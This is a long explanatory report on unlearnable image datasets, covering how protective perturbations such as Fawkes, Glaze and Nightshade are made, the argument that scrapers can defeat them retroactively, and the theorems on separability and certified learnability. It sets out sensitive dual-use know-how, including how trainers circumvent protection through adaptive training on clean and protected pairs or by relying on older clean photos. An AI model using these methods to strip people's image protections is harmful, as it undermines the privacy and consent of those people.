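# When Unlearnable Image Datasets Can Be Learned: Leaked Clean Images, Detection, and Publishing Only Protected Copies

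## How protected images are made and what they are meant to prevent

An unlearnable image dataset is a collection of pictures altered slightly before publication so that a machine-learning model trained on them does badly on ordinary pictures. Most people never notice the alteration, and the pictures can still be viewed and shared. Methods of this kind began to appear around 2019. They are usually a response to scraping, the automatic collection of images from the web. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) pointed to Clearview.ai, a company that had gathered more than three billion online photos and built a face recognition system from them without anyone's consent. Artists have a similar complaint about image generators. Companies have a more commercial motive, since a social media firm might want to show its users' photos to the public and still keep rivals from training on them.

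In this report, the publisher is whoever alters the images and releases them, and the trainer is whoever collects them and trains a model on them without permission. An altered image is called a protected image, and an unaltered one is called a clean image. The alteration is a small number added to each value in the picture, and is called the perturbation or the noise.

The original papers use different names for these parties. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) calls the publisher the defender. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes nearly the same act but calls the publisher the attacker, or the poisoner, and the trainer the victim. Shan and colleagues call people guarding their own privacy "attackers". The names vary because these methods descend from research on data poisoning, where the attacker is a saboteur who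 spoils someone else's model by tampering with its training data. When owners began using the same tampering to protect their own images, some researchers kept the old labels and others swapped them. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) swaps them on purpose and uses "protector" and "adversary".

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unlearnable data from similar techniques by when they act and what they damage. An adversarial attack alters an image given to a trained model. A backdoor attack alters training data to plant a hidden trigger, but the model otherwise works normally. Machine unlearning removes the influence of some data from a trained model. Unlearnable data acts before training and is meant to make the resulting model perform poorly in general.

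### Measuring the harm and limiting the change

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its training set is a collection of labeled images, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. Clean test accuracy is the share of clean images from outside the training set that the trained network labels correctly. It is the main measure in this report, and a low value means the protection worked. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck. A good network reaches about 95% accuracy on it, and random guessing gives 10%.

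The perturbation is usually limited to 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, and the limit means that each number may change by at most 8 in either direction. If a pixel's red value is 200, for example, the publisher may set it anywhere from 192 to 208. People seldom notice a change this small, which is about 3% of the range. But a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these numbers, and the publisher can choose the change to each one separately, so the changes can form a pattern that a network picks up easily and a person does not see.

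In symbols, the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and $\epsilon$ is 8/255. Huang and colleagues instead allowed 16/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million images.

### Error-minimising noise

For each batch of images, the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong and close to zero when they are right and confident. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. An image whose loss is already near zero barely changes the parameters. Huang and colleagues reasoned that if the publisher added noise that brought an image's loss close to zero in advance, the network would have "nothing" left to learn from it.

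They wrote the task as a double minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image with label $y$ from the clean dataset $D_c$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The network $f'$, with parameters $\theta$, is a source model that the publisher trains only to make the noise. The inner minimisation adjusts the perturbation to minimise the source model's loss, and the outer one adjusts the parameters to minimise the same loss. Adversarial training, the standard way of hardening a network against malicious inputs, has the same form, except that its inner step increases the loss.

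Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the publisher alternates between the two halves:

1. Train the source model for a few update steps on the images with their current noise. Huang and colleagues used ten steps for CIFAR-10.
2. Hold the model still and adjust the noise. For each image, compute in which direction each of the 3,072 numbers would have to move to lower the loss, and move all of them a small step that way. One step is a tenth of the limit, or 0.8 brightness levels. Whatever drifts more than 8 levels from the original gets clipped back.
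3. Check how often the source model is wrong on the protected images. If the error rate has dropped below a threshold, stop. Otherwise return to the first step.

The source model's training turns have to be much shorter than ordinary training. This is probably because a fully trained model would already recognise the clean images from their real content, leaving no error for the noise to remove.

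The noise comes in two forms. Sample-wise noise is a separate pattern for each image, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 patterns. The publisher takes 20 small steps per image in every round and stops when the error rate falls below 1%. Class-wise noise is one pattern shared by all images with the same label, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten. The publisher carries each pattern from image to image within its class, adjusts it by one step at each, and stops when the error rate falls below 10%. This can be done with a fifth of the training images. Class-wise noise therefore takes only about 10% of the time of a normal training run to make, compared with about 60% for sample-wise noise. It is also easier to expose, since anyone who works out the pattern on one image can subtract it from every other image in the class.

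Huang and colleagues then protected every image in the training set and trained new networks from scratch. These are their results for ResNet-18, a common network of 18 layers, as clean test accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Blind guessing | Sample-wise: before → after | Class-wise: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 96.02 → 8.22 | 95.98 → 9.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.77 → 19.93 | 94.95 → 16.42 |
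| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 70.96 → 14.81 | 70.50 → 3.95 |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 1 | 60.42 → 12.20 | 76.52 → 2.70 |

(The two ImageNet baselines differ because the sample-wise test used only a fifth of the images, to save computing time.)

The drop in accuracy in the CIFAR-10 row, from about 95% to 19.93% or 16.42%, prompted most of the later work. Accuracy also fell when the trainer used a different network from the publisher's. With sample-wise noise made on ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50 reached 18.89% and DenseNet-121, which has another design, reached 20.25%. The older VGG-11 did somewhat better at 29.00%. So the publisher does not have to guess which network the trainer will use. But the publisher in this experiment had two large advantages. It had access to the whole training set while making the noise, and the trainer had no clean images.

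### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues went the other way and pushed the loss up. They first trained a network on clean images and froze it. They then altered each image to make this frozen network as wrong as possible about it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

The parameters $\theta^*$ stay fixed, so the method takes 250 small steps per image, without alternating, within the same 8/255 limit. The images keep their true labels. They are made the same way as ordinary adversarial examples, which are images that fool a trained classifier, but they are used in a training set.

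The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on such images fell from 94.56% to 6.25% on CIFAR-10. A network that had merely failed to learn would not usually score below chance. Fowl and colleagues attribute the result to noise that carries real features of the wrong class. Suppose the noise pushes pictures of dogs towards "cat". The pictures are still labeled "dog", so the new network learns to associate cat features with that label and then classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. To check this explanation, they gave each protected image the label that the frozen network assigned to it. A new ResNet-18 trained with these "wrong" labels reached 75.69%. A trainer cannot normally relabel the images this way, because doing so requires the publisher's frozen network.

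A targeted variant moves the images in each class towards a fixed wrong class. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 at the usual noise limit. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, untargeted noise reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while targeted noise reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues think untargeted noise pushes images into a small number of classes, so it is a poor guide to the labels and easy for a network to disregard.

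Their success conflicts with an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues, who also tried error-maximising noise with a separate pattern for each image and reported that networks still learned without much trouble. The earlier work used 20 steps to make the noise, and the later work used 250. Fowl and colleagues also applied the random image changes that trainers routinely use while making the noise, so that it would survive them. That probably explains much of the difference in results. The later result has prevailed. *SoK*, a systematic review of work on unlearnable data and machine unlearning (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), describes error-maximising noise as typically stronger in the sample-wise form and error-minimising noise as often stronger in the class-wise form. The choice also depends on whether the publisher has a model already trained on clean images. Error-maximising noise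 requires one, but it lets the publisher process pictures as they arrive.

### The shortcut account

Surprisingly, lowering the loss and raising it both ruin a training set. The usual explanation now comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who argue in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that both methods give the model a shortcut to learn.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. The textbook example is a network that learns to recognise cows from photos in which they stand on grass. The grass predicts "cow" well enough in those photos and is simpler than the shape of a cow, so the network comes to depend on it and fails on cows without grass. The perturbation on a protected image is the same kind of shortcut. It goes with the label and is much simpler than the real content, so a network trained on it has little pressure to learn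 anything else. Clean test images lack the perturbation, so the network classifies them poorly. Yu and colleagues supported this explanation by showing that even a linear classifier can sort the perturbations by label, and that artificial patterns with this property, made in seconds, do the same damage as noise that takes hours to compute.

This account also corrects the original one, which implied that a network should fail to train on protected images because they leave nothing to learn. Fowl and colleagues found that ResNet-18 reached 99.99% accuracy on their protected images but only 6.16% on the clean versions of the same pictures. The network had learned a great deal, but what it learned was useless without the noise. Huang and colleagues partly anticipated this, since they also described their aim as a strong correlation between noise and label. They noticed that purely random noise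 can work if all images of a class share it, although a trainer could get around that noise by stopping training early.

Error-maximising noise is a partial exception. Its features do occur in ordinary images, but under a different label, so networks trained on images with this noise score below chance rather than near chance.

### Faces and artistic styles

So far the trainer has been building a classifier that learns from the protected images. Many face recognition systems instead use a feature extractor, a network that turns a photo into a list of numbers so that two photos of one person get similar lists. The operator keeps a gallery of photos with known names. To identify someone in a new photo, the system computes that photo's list and finds the gallery photo with the most similar list, so it doesn't need to have been trained on photos of that person.

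Fawkes is designed for the case where someone trains a model on the user's photos. It shifts the features of each photo towards those of a different person, so that the model learns to associate the user with the wrong features. LowKey (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) is designed for systems that match new photos against a gallery. It moves the features of a gallery photo far from those of the original, so that they are no longer close to the features of a new photo of the same person.

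Huang and colleagues found this difference in their face experiment. They protected the photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in a training set. A classifier then recognised clean photos of those 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. But when they used the same network as a feature extractor to judge whether two photos showed the same person, it still did well on the protected people, because it had learned what distinguishes faces from the photos of the thousands of others. Matching collapsed only when they protected all 10,575 people. The score fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person can therefore spoil what a classifier learns about them, but preventing someone from building a general feature extractor requires protecting nearly everyone's photos.

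With art, the trainer wants a generator that imitates a particular artist's style. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing image generator a little further on the artist's work, and about 20 pictures can be enough. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) shifts each artwork's features towards another style, so that the fine-tuned generator imitates the wrong one. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) combines noise that raises the generator's own training loss with noise that pulls the picture's internal code towards an unrelated image, under a looser limit of 17/255. It is meant to disrupt direct editing of a picture as well as fine-tuning. Test accuracy can't measure this kind of protection, so the Glaze team asked artists whether the imitation had failed. Glaze did well by that measure at first, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative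 AI* (2024) reports that low-effort processing defeated later versions of both tools.

### The range of methods in 2026

There are now dozens of ways to make protected images. Zhang, Xia and colleagues sort them into methods that work on the training error, as above, methods that insert a shortcut directly without computing gradients, and methods that move an image's features, a group in which they include Fawkes and Glaze. The direct shortcuts can be as crude as changing one pixel per image, at a position chosen for the class, or blurring each class in its own way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues group the methods differently. They treat face filters as a separate family because those act on recognition, and they add a group of methods designed around how the trainer is likely to train, for instance by starting from a network already trained on other data. Researchers have also applied the idea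 to text, speech, music, video and medical scans.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tabulate 48 unlearnable-example methods and credit only three with an external evaluation, meaning a test on systems or people outside the method developers' control. Across all the kinds of protection they cover, they find that most tests assume the trainer does little or nothing to get around the protection.

A real trainer may have more options than the one in the 2021 experiments. Clean images might leak through old uploads, photos posted by friends, or other people's pictures of the same kind of thing, and in Huang and colleagues' tests a modest share of clean images restored most of the accuracy. How much of the protection does a leak undo, and does it help the trainer learn from the protected images, or only do without them? The trainer might also be able to detect the protected images and then discard them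 or try to clean them. A publisher might try to prevent leaks by releasing only protected images from the start and deleting the originals, but would the protection then last?

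## The argument that the trainer acts last

In the experiments described so far, the publisher alters the images once and the trainer trains on them once. But people share photos for years, and a company that collects them can keep every one. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that, because of this difference, perturbations can't protect faces. The publisher has to choose a perturbation before the trainer chooses a training method, and can't change it once the trainer has the image. They also tested Fawkes and LowKey, but intended the argument to cover any perturbation.

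### The static and the dynamic game

They set the argument out as two security games. A security game, a device from cryptography, is a list of moves with a rule for who wins. The static game has four moves:

1. The publisher draws clean images $X$ with labels $Y$ from a distribution $\mathbb{D}$, such as all the photos that someone might take of a certain person.
2. The publisher makes protected versions, $X_{\text{adv}} = \text{protect}(X)$, and releases them. The trainer also gets the labels, since a photo on a personal profile usually comes with a name.
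3. The trainer produces a model, $f = \text{train}(X_{\text{adv}}, Y)$.
4. The model receives a new clean image $x$ from the same distribution, whose true label is $y$.

The publisher wins if $f(x) \neq y$ and the protected images still look like the originals. In 2020, Shan and colleagues announced that Fawkes gave more than 95% protection "regardless of how trackers train their models". They had evidence only for this game, because they could not yet test the training methods of 2021.

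The dynamic game repeats these moves in rounds. In round $i$ the publisher draws new images, protects them with the best method it then has, $\text{protect}_i$, and releases them. The trainer adds them to its store and trains on any part of the store it likes:

$$f_i = \text{train}_i(S), \qquad S \subseteq \{(X_{\text{adv},1}, Y_1), \ldots, (X_{\text{adv},i}, Y_i)\}$$

Both sides may change their methods between rounds. The trainer can apply a new method to everything in the store, but the publisher can apply one only to images it has not yet released.

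Suppose a woman posts 20 photos of herself each year and always uses the newest protection tool:

| Year | Tool on the new photos | Tools the trainer can defeat | Photos the trainer uses | Does the model recognise her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | year 1 | no |
| 2 | B | A | year 1 | yes |
| 3 | C | A | year 1 | yes |

In the second year the trainer finds a method that learns her face from the photos protected with tool A. The method doesn't work on her new photos, which are protected with tool B, so the trainer leaves them out. In the third year she switches to tool C, which is better than tool B. The trainer has found no new method since, but it doesn't need one, because last year's model still recognises her.

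Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this a retroactive defence. Once the trainer has a method that resists an earlier round's perturbations, it can train on the images from that round and ignore later ones until it can defeat the newer tools too. To stay unrecognised, the publisher therefore needs every batch of images to withstand every method that the trainer has at the time or finds later. With one new tool and one new method per round, there are $k(k+1)/2$ such pairings of batch and method after $k$ rounds, which is 6 after three rounds and 55 after ten. The trainer needs to succeed in only one pairing, provided the batch contains enough photos.

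Carlini (2022), a co-author of the paper, made the same point in terms of quantifiers in a talk, *A Last-Minute Keynote*, which described the requirement as a single perturbation that works for all models. Research on adversarial examples mostly supports a weaker claim, that for any given model some perturbation fools it. The weaker claim is enough for someone who tries to hide from a camera with patterned glasses or make-up, because they have the advantage of acting after the operator has chosen a model.

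### What the argument assumes

The argument requires the trainer to have kept the images. A face recognition company that scrapes continuously will have done so, but someone who decides next month to imitate an illustrator will have no saved copies. The illustrator can still hinder that imitator by replacing the old files with newly protected ones. The Glaze Project, the team behind Glaze, counts on artists to do this and to "re-glaze their images as needed". Replacing the files helps only to the extent that nobody else has kept and shared the earlier ones.

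The subject must also change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a model trained on photos of someone aged 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30, so a perturbation on a face may have to last a decade or more. An artist's early style may be good enough for an imitator, and ships and trucks like those in CIFAR-10 change little. But a trainer that wants a model of a clothing chain's current stock can't get one by ignoring the later images and learning only from two-year-old photos, which show clothes the chain no longer sells.

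Finally, the argument requires training methods to improve in a way that happens to defeat old perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested something close to this on ImageNet. They altered images by up to 16/255 to fool four leading models of 2015, then tested later models on them. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered images correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57%, while accuracy on clean images rose only from 76% to 83%. Progress was uneven, since one model from 2018 reached 49% and two from 2019 stayed below 30%. This evidence is indirect, because the images were made to fool trained classifiers and nobody trained on them. Direct tests with newer face recognition models gave broadly similar results.

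Human vision gives a further reason to expect improvement, because it learns from protected images without trouble. A protected photo has to look normal, so a person who has seen only protected photos of a stranger could still recognise that stranger in the street. We can't infer from this when a trainer will have a system that can do the same, but it is hard to believe that a small perturbation could work permanently, at least for faces.

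### Why adapting is easier for the trainer

The trainer doesn't have to wait for general progress if it can study the protection tool. A tool must be easy to get for ordinary people to use it, so the trainer can get it too. Fawkes is open-source software, and LowKey runs on a website. The trainer can put its own photos through the tool to get matched pairs of clean and protected images, then train a model to treat the two alike, without understanding how the tool works. The trainer's model is usually secret, so the publisher can't study it in the same way and may never learn whether the protection worked.

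When Fawkes came out, the head of Clearview, Hoan Ton-That, made a crude version of this point, saying that his company could use Fawkes to get better at reading altered images. Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, replied through his department, UChicago CS, that training on protected photos would corrupt the model, because the company would not know which of a user's photos were protected. That reply does not account for photos the company protects itself, because it would know which of those were protected. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later trained a model on pairs of clean and protected photos, and it resisted both Fawkes and LowKey. They note that this is easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the perturbation is fixed instead of changing to suit the model.

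The Glaze Project says it keeps Glaze's code private "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Trainers can't read the code, but they can still download the free program and run it to get matched pairs. Glaze and its companion tool Nightshade have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise the possibility in a footnote that a secret might work better if each user had a different one. The tool would use a random key, known only to the user, to help calculate the perturbation. The trainer could still run the tool with other keys, but a model hardened against those perturbations would, ideally, remain vulnerable to the user's. They say that existing tools don't achieve this and leave the design as an open problem.

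Protecting images with a secret key is probably hard. Perturbations made with different keys would all have to mislead the same kinds of network within the same small limit, so they might well have much in common, and the trainer could generate examples with thousands of keys to find out what they share. Varying the perturbation is not enough by itself, as Glaze shows. The Glaze Project states that the change Glaze makes is different for each artwork, yet researchers built LightShed, a program that learned to find and remove such changes by training on clean and protected versions of the same images. One of the researchers, Hanna Foerster, told Fast Company Middle East that the change looks different from image to image but "it's still the same process". A secret key would have to alter the process in ways that a network could not learn from other people's keys. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues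 add that, even then, the trainer could wait for a better model that resists the perturbation for unrelated reasons.

### Photos from before the tools existed

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that even a perturbation no future model could overcome would come too late for most people, because many already have clean photos online. The trainer can collect photos posted before the first face protection tools appeared and match new pictures against them. This requires only a date for each photo, not a detector, access to a protection tool or an advance in computer vision.

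Zhao had answered an early form of this objection too. He said that Clearview's billions of stored photos were spread over many millions of people, and that each user's protected photos would eventually outnumber the older ones. This answer works if the trainer uses all of a person's photos, but if the trainer sorts them by date and uses only the older ones, the number of protected photos makes no difference.

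The strategy needs old photos, which not everyone has. A child who was four when Fawkes appeared in 2020 may have had few pictures online, and those may not show well what the child looks like at sixteen. The same problem applies to an artist whose career began later, and to new work in a style the artist had not used before. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), Shawn Shan, who worked on Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade, confirmed that it was too late for images that companies had already scraped and used.

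### Whether an arms race is possible

In an arms race, each side must be able to respond to the other's last move. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no arms race can exist here. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* reports that reviewers of the paper were reluctant to accept such a definitive conclusion.

The paper describes a short series of moves and countermoves between the trainer and users. In one of its designs, the trainer runs its most accurate face recognition model first and uses a more robust model only when the first finds no close match. This works because Fawkes and LowKey push a user's photos away from everybody's face, so the first model has low confidence. Users could respond by colluding. User A could alter photos to resemble user B, so that the first model confidently mistakes B for A. The trainer could then check whether the matching photo is protected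 and, if so, use the robust model. Users would then have to fool this check too. According to the paper, users would probably lose this contest because they must release their photos before the trainer decides what to add.

The argument seems right for a photo the trainer has already stored, because the publisher can no longer change that copy and any success by the trainer is permanent. But it doesn't guarantee that the trainer will succeed. Publishers and trainers can also still compete over future images, which matters to anyone whose older images are of no use to a trainer. The University of Chicago described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the Fawkes developers and Microsoft's Azure face recognition system. Such a race can exist even if the trainer acts last on each stored photo, since an update to Fawkes may protect new photos from Azure but do nothing for those already collected.

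The Nightshade team's position is similar. Nightshade alters images so that a generator trained on enough of them learns to mistake one subject for another, such as a dog for a cat. The American Genius quotes the team as saying that the tool is unlikely to stay future-proof but "can easily evolve" to keep pace with countermeasures. Updating the tool, however, doesn't change the images that people have already altered with it and released.

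### Delay, cost and deterrence

In their better replies, the developers accept that protection may fail one day but deny that this makes it useless. The Glaze Project calls Glaze "not a permanent solution", citing Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and presents it as a first step until the law catches up. In June 2024, replying to a later paper that defeated Glaze, the team wrote that a tool can do a great deal of good even if someone eventually breaks it, because imitators harm artists every day. It compared Glaze to spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software, none of which is guaranteed to keep working.

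The comparison is only partly apt. A spam filter's operator acts last, because the filter examines a message after the spammer has written it, whereas an artist acts first. Last year's painting is also still worth imitating, unlike last year's spam, which is worthless. The reply about delay is much stronger for images that lose their value quickly, although the Glaze team doesn't make that case. This point follows from the condition that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues put on their own argument, that a face's protection must last as long as the face stays much the same. If a shop's product photos matter for six months and the trainer needs a year to defeat the protection, the protection has lasted long enough.

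Others appeal to cost. The Fawkes team hoped to make face recognition without consent more difficult and expensive. In Scientific American, Zhao argues similarly that if Nightshade makes training slower or more costly, companies might prefer to pay for image rights. For this to work, dealing with protected images only has to cost more than a licence. But the cost per image may be tiny for the largest scrapers. A company that spent $1 million on a system to detect and clean protected images, and ran it on a billion of them, would have spent a tenth of a cent on each, plus running costs. A person imitating one artist can't spread the cost over so many images, but may not have to build anything, because ready-made image processing has defeated some versions of these tools.

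Nightshade's developers also want to discourage companies from ignoring artists' requests to be left out. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes them as saying that the tool puts "a small incremental price on each piece of data" that a company takes without permission. Deterrence can work even when the trainer acts last, because if a company detects the protected images and throws them away, an artist who wanted to be left out has succeeded. But the company might instead store the images until it has a method that works, so the threat is useful mainly for the current round of training. It also doesn't help a person whose older, clean photos remain in the collection.

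Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people should press for laws against invasive face recognition. The ICLR blog post also supports legislation in the long run but argues for technical tools as a stopgap, since legislation is slow and differs between countries. Emily Wenger, who co-led the Fawkes project, doubted that regulation alone would stop companies from exploiting loopholes.

### The claim about false security

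Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also argue that the tools leave some people worse off than if the tools had never existed. In their view, some privacy-conscious people who would never have put photos of themselves online now do so because they believe the tool protects them, and when the protection fails, a company has photos of their faces.

For this to happen, the protection has to fail, and people have to share more photos because they have it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested whether the protection fails but only asserted that people share more. The ICLR blog post repeats that claim without adding evidence, and nobody seems to have measured it. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021, but we can't tell from downloads how many photos they then posted, or how many they would have posted anyway. A reasonable test would offer the tool to some people and not to others, and compare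 how much the two groups shared.

In 2020 Shan, a member of the Fawkes team, recommended that users who already had many photos online "release even more images of themselves, all cloaked", so that protected photos would outnumber clean ones. Anyone who followed this advice shared more photos because of Fawkes, but it is unknown how many people did.

The Glaze team rejects the claim that imperfect protection is worse than none, and believes that most artists understand the fight is ongoing. It offers no measurement either. In a talk on releasing Glaze, Shan (2023) listed among the risks that people might misunderstand it and that it was not future-proof, so the team had at least considered the problem. The objection is probably weaker for artists anyway, because many of them have to show their work to get commissions and would post it with or without Glaze. Someone who would otherwise have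 stayed offline has much more to lose if the protection fails.

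## What has been proved about separability and learnability

The argument that the trainer acts last would fail if a publisher could prove, before releasing any images, that no training method could learn from them. Four groups of researchers have proved theorems about protected images, but none of the theorems establishes this. Clean test accuracy is hard to analyze because it depends on everything the trainer does, so each group analyzes a simpler quantity and argues or shows by experiment that it is associated with low accuracy. The link between that quantity and accuracy is usually the weak point.

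### Linear separability

For each class, a linear classifier multiplies every number in an image by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the class with the highest score. A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every image in it correctly. Ordinary photographs are far from separable. In Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, a linear classifier trained on the clean CIFAR-10 images labeled only 46.53% of them correctly. Yu and colleagues had already found that the perturbations added to protect images are separable on their own. Zhu, Yu and Gao proved that, for certain kinds of noise, the protected images are separable too.

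An example with two classes shows why. Suppose a publisher draws a random string of 3,072 plus and minus signs, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the publisher adds 8/255 times this string to every picture of a cat and subtracts it from every picture of a dog. A classifier can then score a picture by subtracting 0.5 from each value, multiplying each result by the matching sign, and adding everything up. The noise contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, for a cat and about −96 for a dog. The photograph itself contributes 3,072 terms with random signs, which mostly cancel out. If the values typically lie 0.25 from 0.5, the size of this sum is typically about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14. Cats therefore score about 96, give or take 14, and dogs about −96, give or take 14. The classifier would make a mistake only if the photograph's contribution were about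 seven times its typical size, which practically never happens.

Larger images make this easier still, because the contribution of the noise grows with the number of values and that of the photograph only with its square root. The theorem makes this precise for $N$ images in $C$ classes, with $d$ values per image. Each class gets its own random pattern, in which every entry is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal chance. The protected dataset is then linearly separable with probability at least

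$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The proof uses the patterns themselves as the classifier's weights. The score of the correct class then includes $d\epsilon^2$, the pattern's dot product with itself. The classifier could still fail if a photograph happened to resemble one of the patterns, or if two patterns resembled each other. Both are unlikely by a standard inequality that limits how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its average. If the first effect stays below a third of $d\epsilon^2$ and the second below a quarter, the correct class scores more than 8/12 of $d\epsilon^2$ and every other class less than 7/12. The factor $NC$ comes from adding the chances of failure over all images and classes.

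For CIFAR-10 at the usual limit, this formula gives a lower bound of minus 845,000 on the probability, which guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the bound becomes positive only above about 253,000 values per image, equivalent to a colour picture roughly 290 pixels square. But when Zhu, Yu and Gao added such patterns to CIFAR-10, the classifier from the proof labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. The bound is so low because the proof has to cover pictures in which every value is at full brightness, and because it assumes the photograph can use up only a third of the signal.

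A second version of the theorem divides the image into $k$ patches and gives each patch a single sign, so $k$ replaces $d$ in the formula. With 16 patches the formula is even further from a guarantee, but a trained linear classifier still fitted 99.87% of the images. Neither version covers the optimised noise that publishers mostly use, and the evidence for that noise is experimental. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, a linear classifier fitted 93.15% of the images when the noise was limited to 2/255 and 99.99% when it was limited to 8/255. Linear classifiers don't normally fit photographs this well, so some detectors treat such a fit as a sign that the images are protected.

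The theorem shows that an easy rule for the training images exists, but not that a deep network will learn only that rule and nothing about the content of the pictures. Zhu, Yu and Gao cite earlier research which found that networks learn roughly linear rules first. That finding makes the outcome plausible, but it isn't a proof about clean test accuracy.

Separability can't be the whole explanation, because protection can also work without it. On CIFAR-100, a linear classifier fitted only 37.41% of images with error-maximising noise, compared with 31.71% of clean ones. Autoregressive noise is a clearer counterexample. Each value is computed from its neighbours by a rule specific to the class, but the resulting pattern differs from image to image, so a linear classifier's fixed pixel weights are of little use. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023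 finding by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues that CIFAR-10 images with this noise are even less separable than clean ones. In the paper's own tests, autoregressive noise cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.45% to 17.41%. It did not harm a simple two-layer network, which reached 56.75% on the same protected images and 56.15% on clean ones.

### Certified learnability

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, start from the number that a publisher really wants, which is the highest clean test accuracy that any network could reach by training on the protected images. Nobody can compute this, since it would mean checking every possible setting of the network's weights. They instead certify a limit for some of those settings, as follows:

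1. The publisher trains a network, the surrogate, on the protected images.
2. The publisher adds random noise to every weight of the surrogate, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and measures the clean test accuracy of the result. Wang and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times.
3. The publisher sorts the 1,000 accuracies and reads off a high percentile, with a small allowance for sampling error. This is the certified $(q,\eta)$-learnability.

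The random draws form a cloud of networks centred on the surrogate. The number $q$ is the probability with which the limit holds for a network drawn from the cloud, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0.9. The number $\eta$ is how far the centre of the cloud may move away from the surrogate before the limit lapses. To allow for such a move, the publisher has to read off a higher percentile than $q$:

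$$\overline{q} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal distribution below that point. With $q = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, the publisher uses the 99.4th percentile instead of the 90th. This works because shifting a normal distribution by a known distance can raise the probability of any set of networks by at most a known amount. The networks above the 99.4th percentile make up 0.6% of the original distribution and at most 10% of the shifted one.

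Wang and colleagues also designed class-wise noise to lower the certified value, by optimising it against many randomly perturbed copies of the surrogate. At $\eta = 1$, the certified value for this noise was 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on 100 classes of ImageNet, all close to the accuracy of blind guessing. These results would almost solve the publisher's problem if they applied to trainers in general.

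The certified limits apply to very few trained networks, however, because they cover networks drawn at random around the surrogate, and training doesn't draw networks at random. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to each moves the network a total distance of about 0.8 × √11,000,000, or 2,650. Almost every sample lies about that far from the surrogate, so shifting the centre by 1 hardly matters. Networks at a distance of 1 or 2 almost never turn up among the samples, but some of them are accurate. For a surrogate trained in the ordinary way on error-minimising noise, the certified value at $\eta = 1$ was only 9.02%, but fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean training images found a network within a distance of 2 that reached nearly 60%.

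The surrogate that Wang and colleagues trained for their own noise was much more resistant, and the same search raised its accuracy to only 12.98%. But a trainer doesn't have to use that surrogate, and when Wang and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on the same protected images, fine-tuning restored its accuracy to 72.37%.

Wang and colleagues argue that the cloud includes the networks that ordinary training produces. They trained ten networks from different random starts and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of about 0.01, well within the spread of the cloud. This shows that the trained networks lie in a region the cloud surrounds, but not that they perform as badly as typical samples from it.

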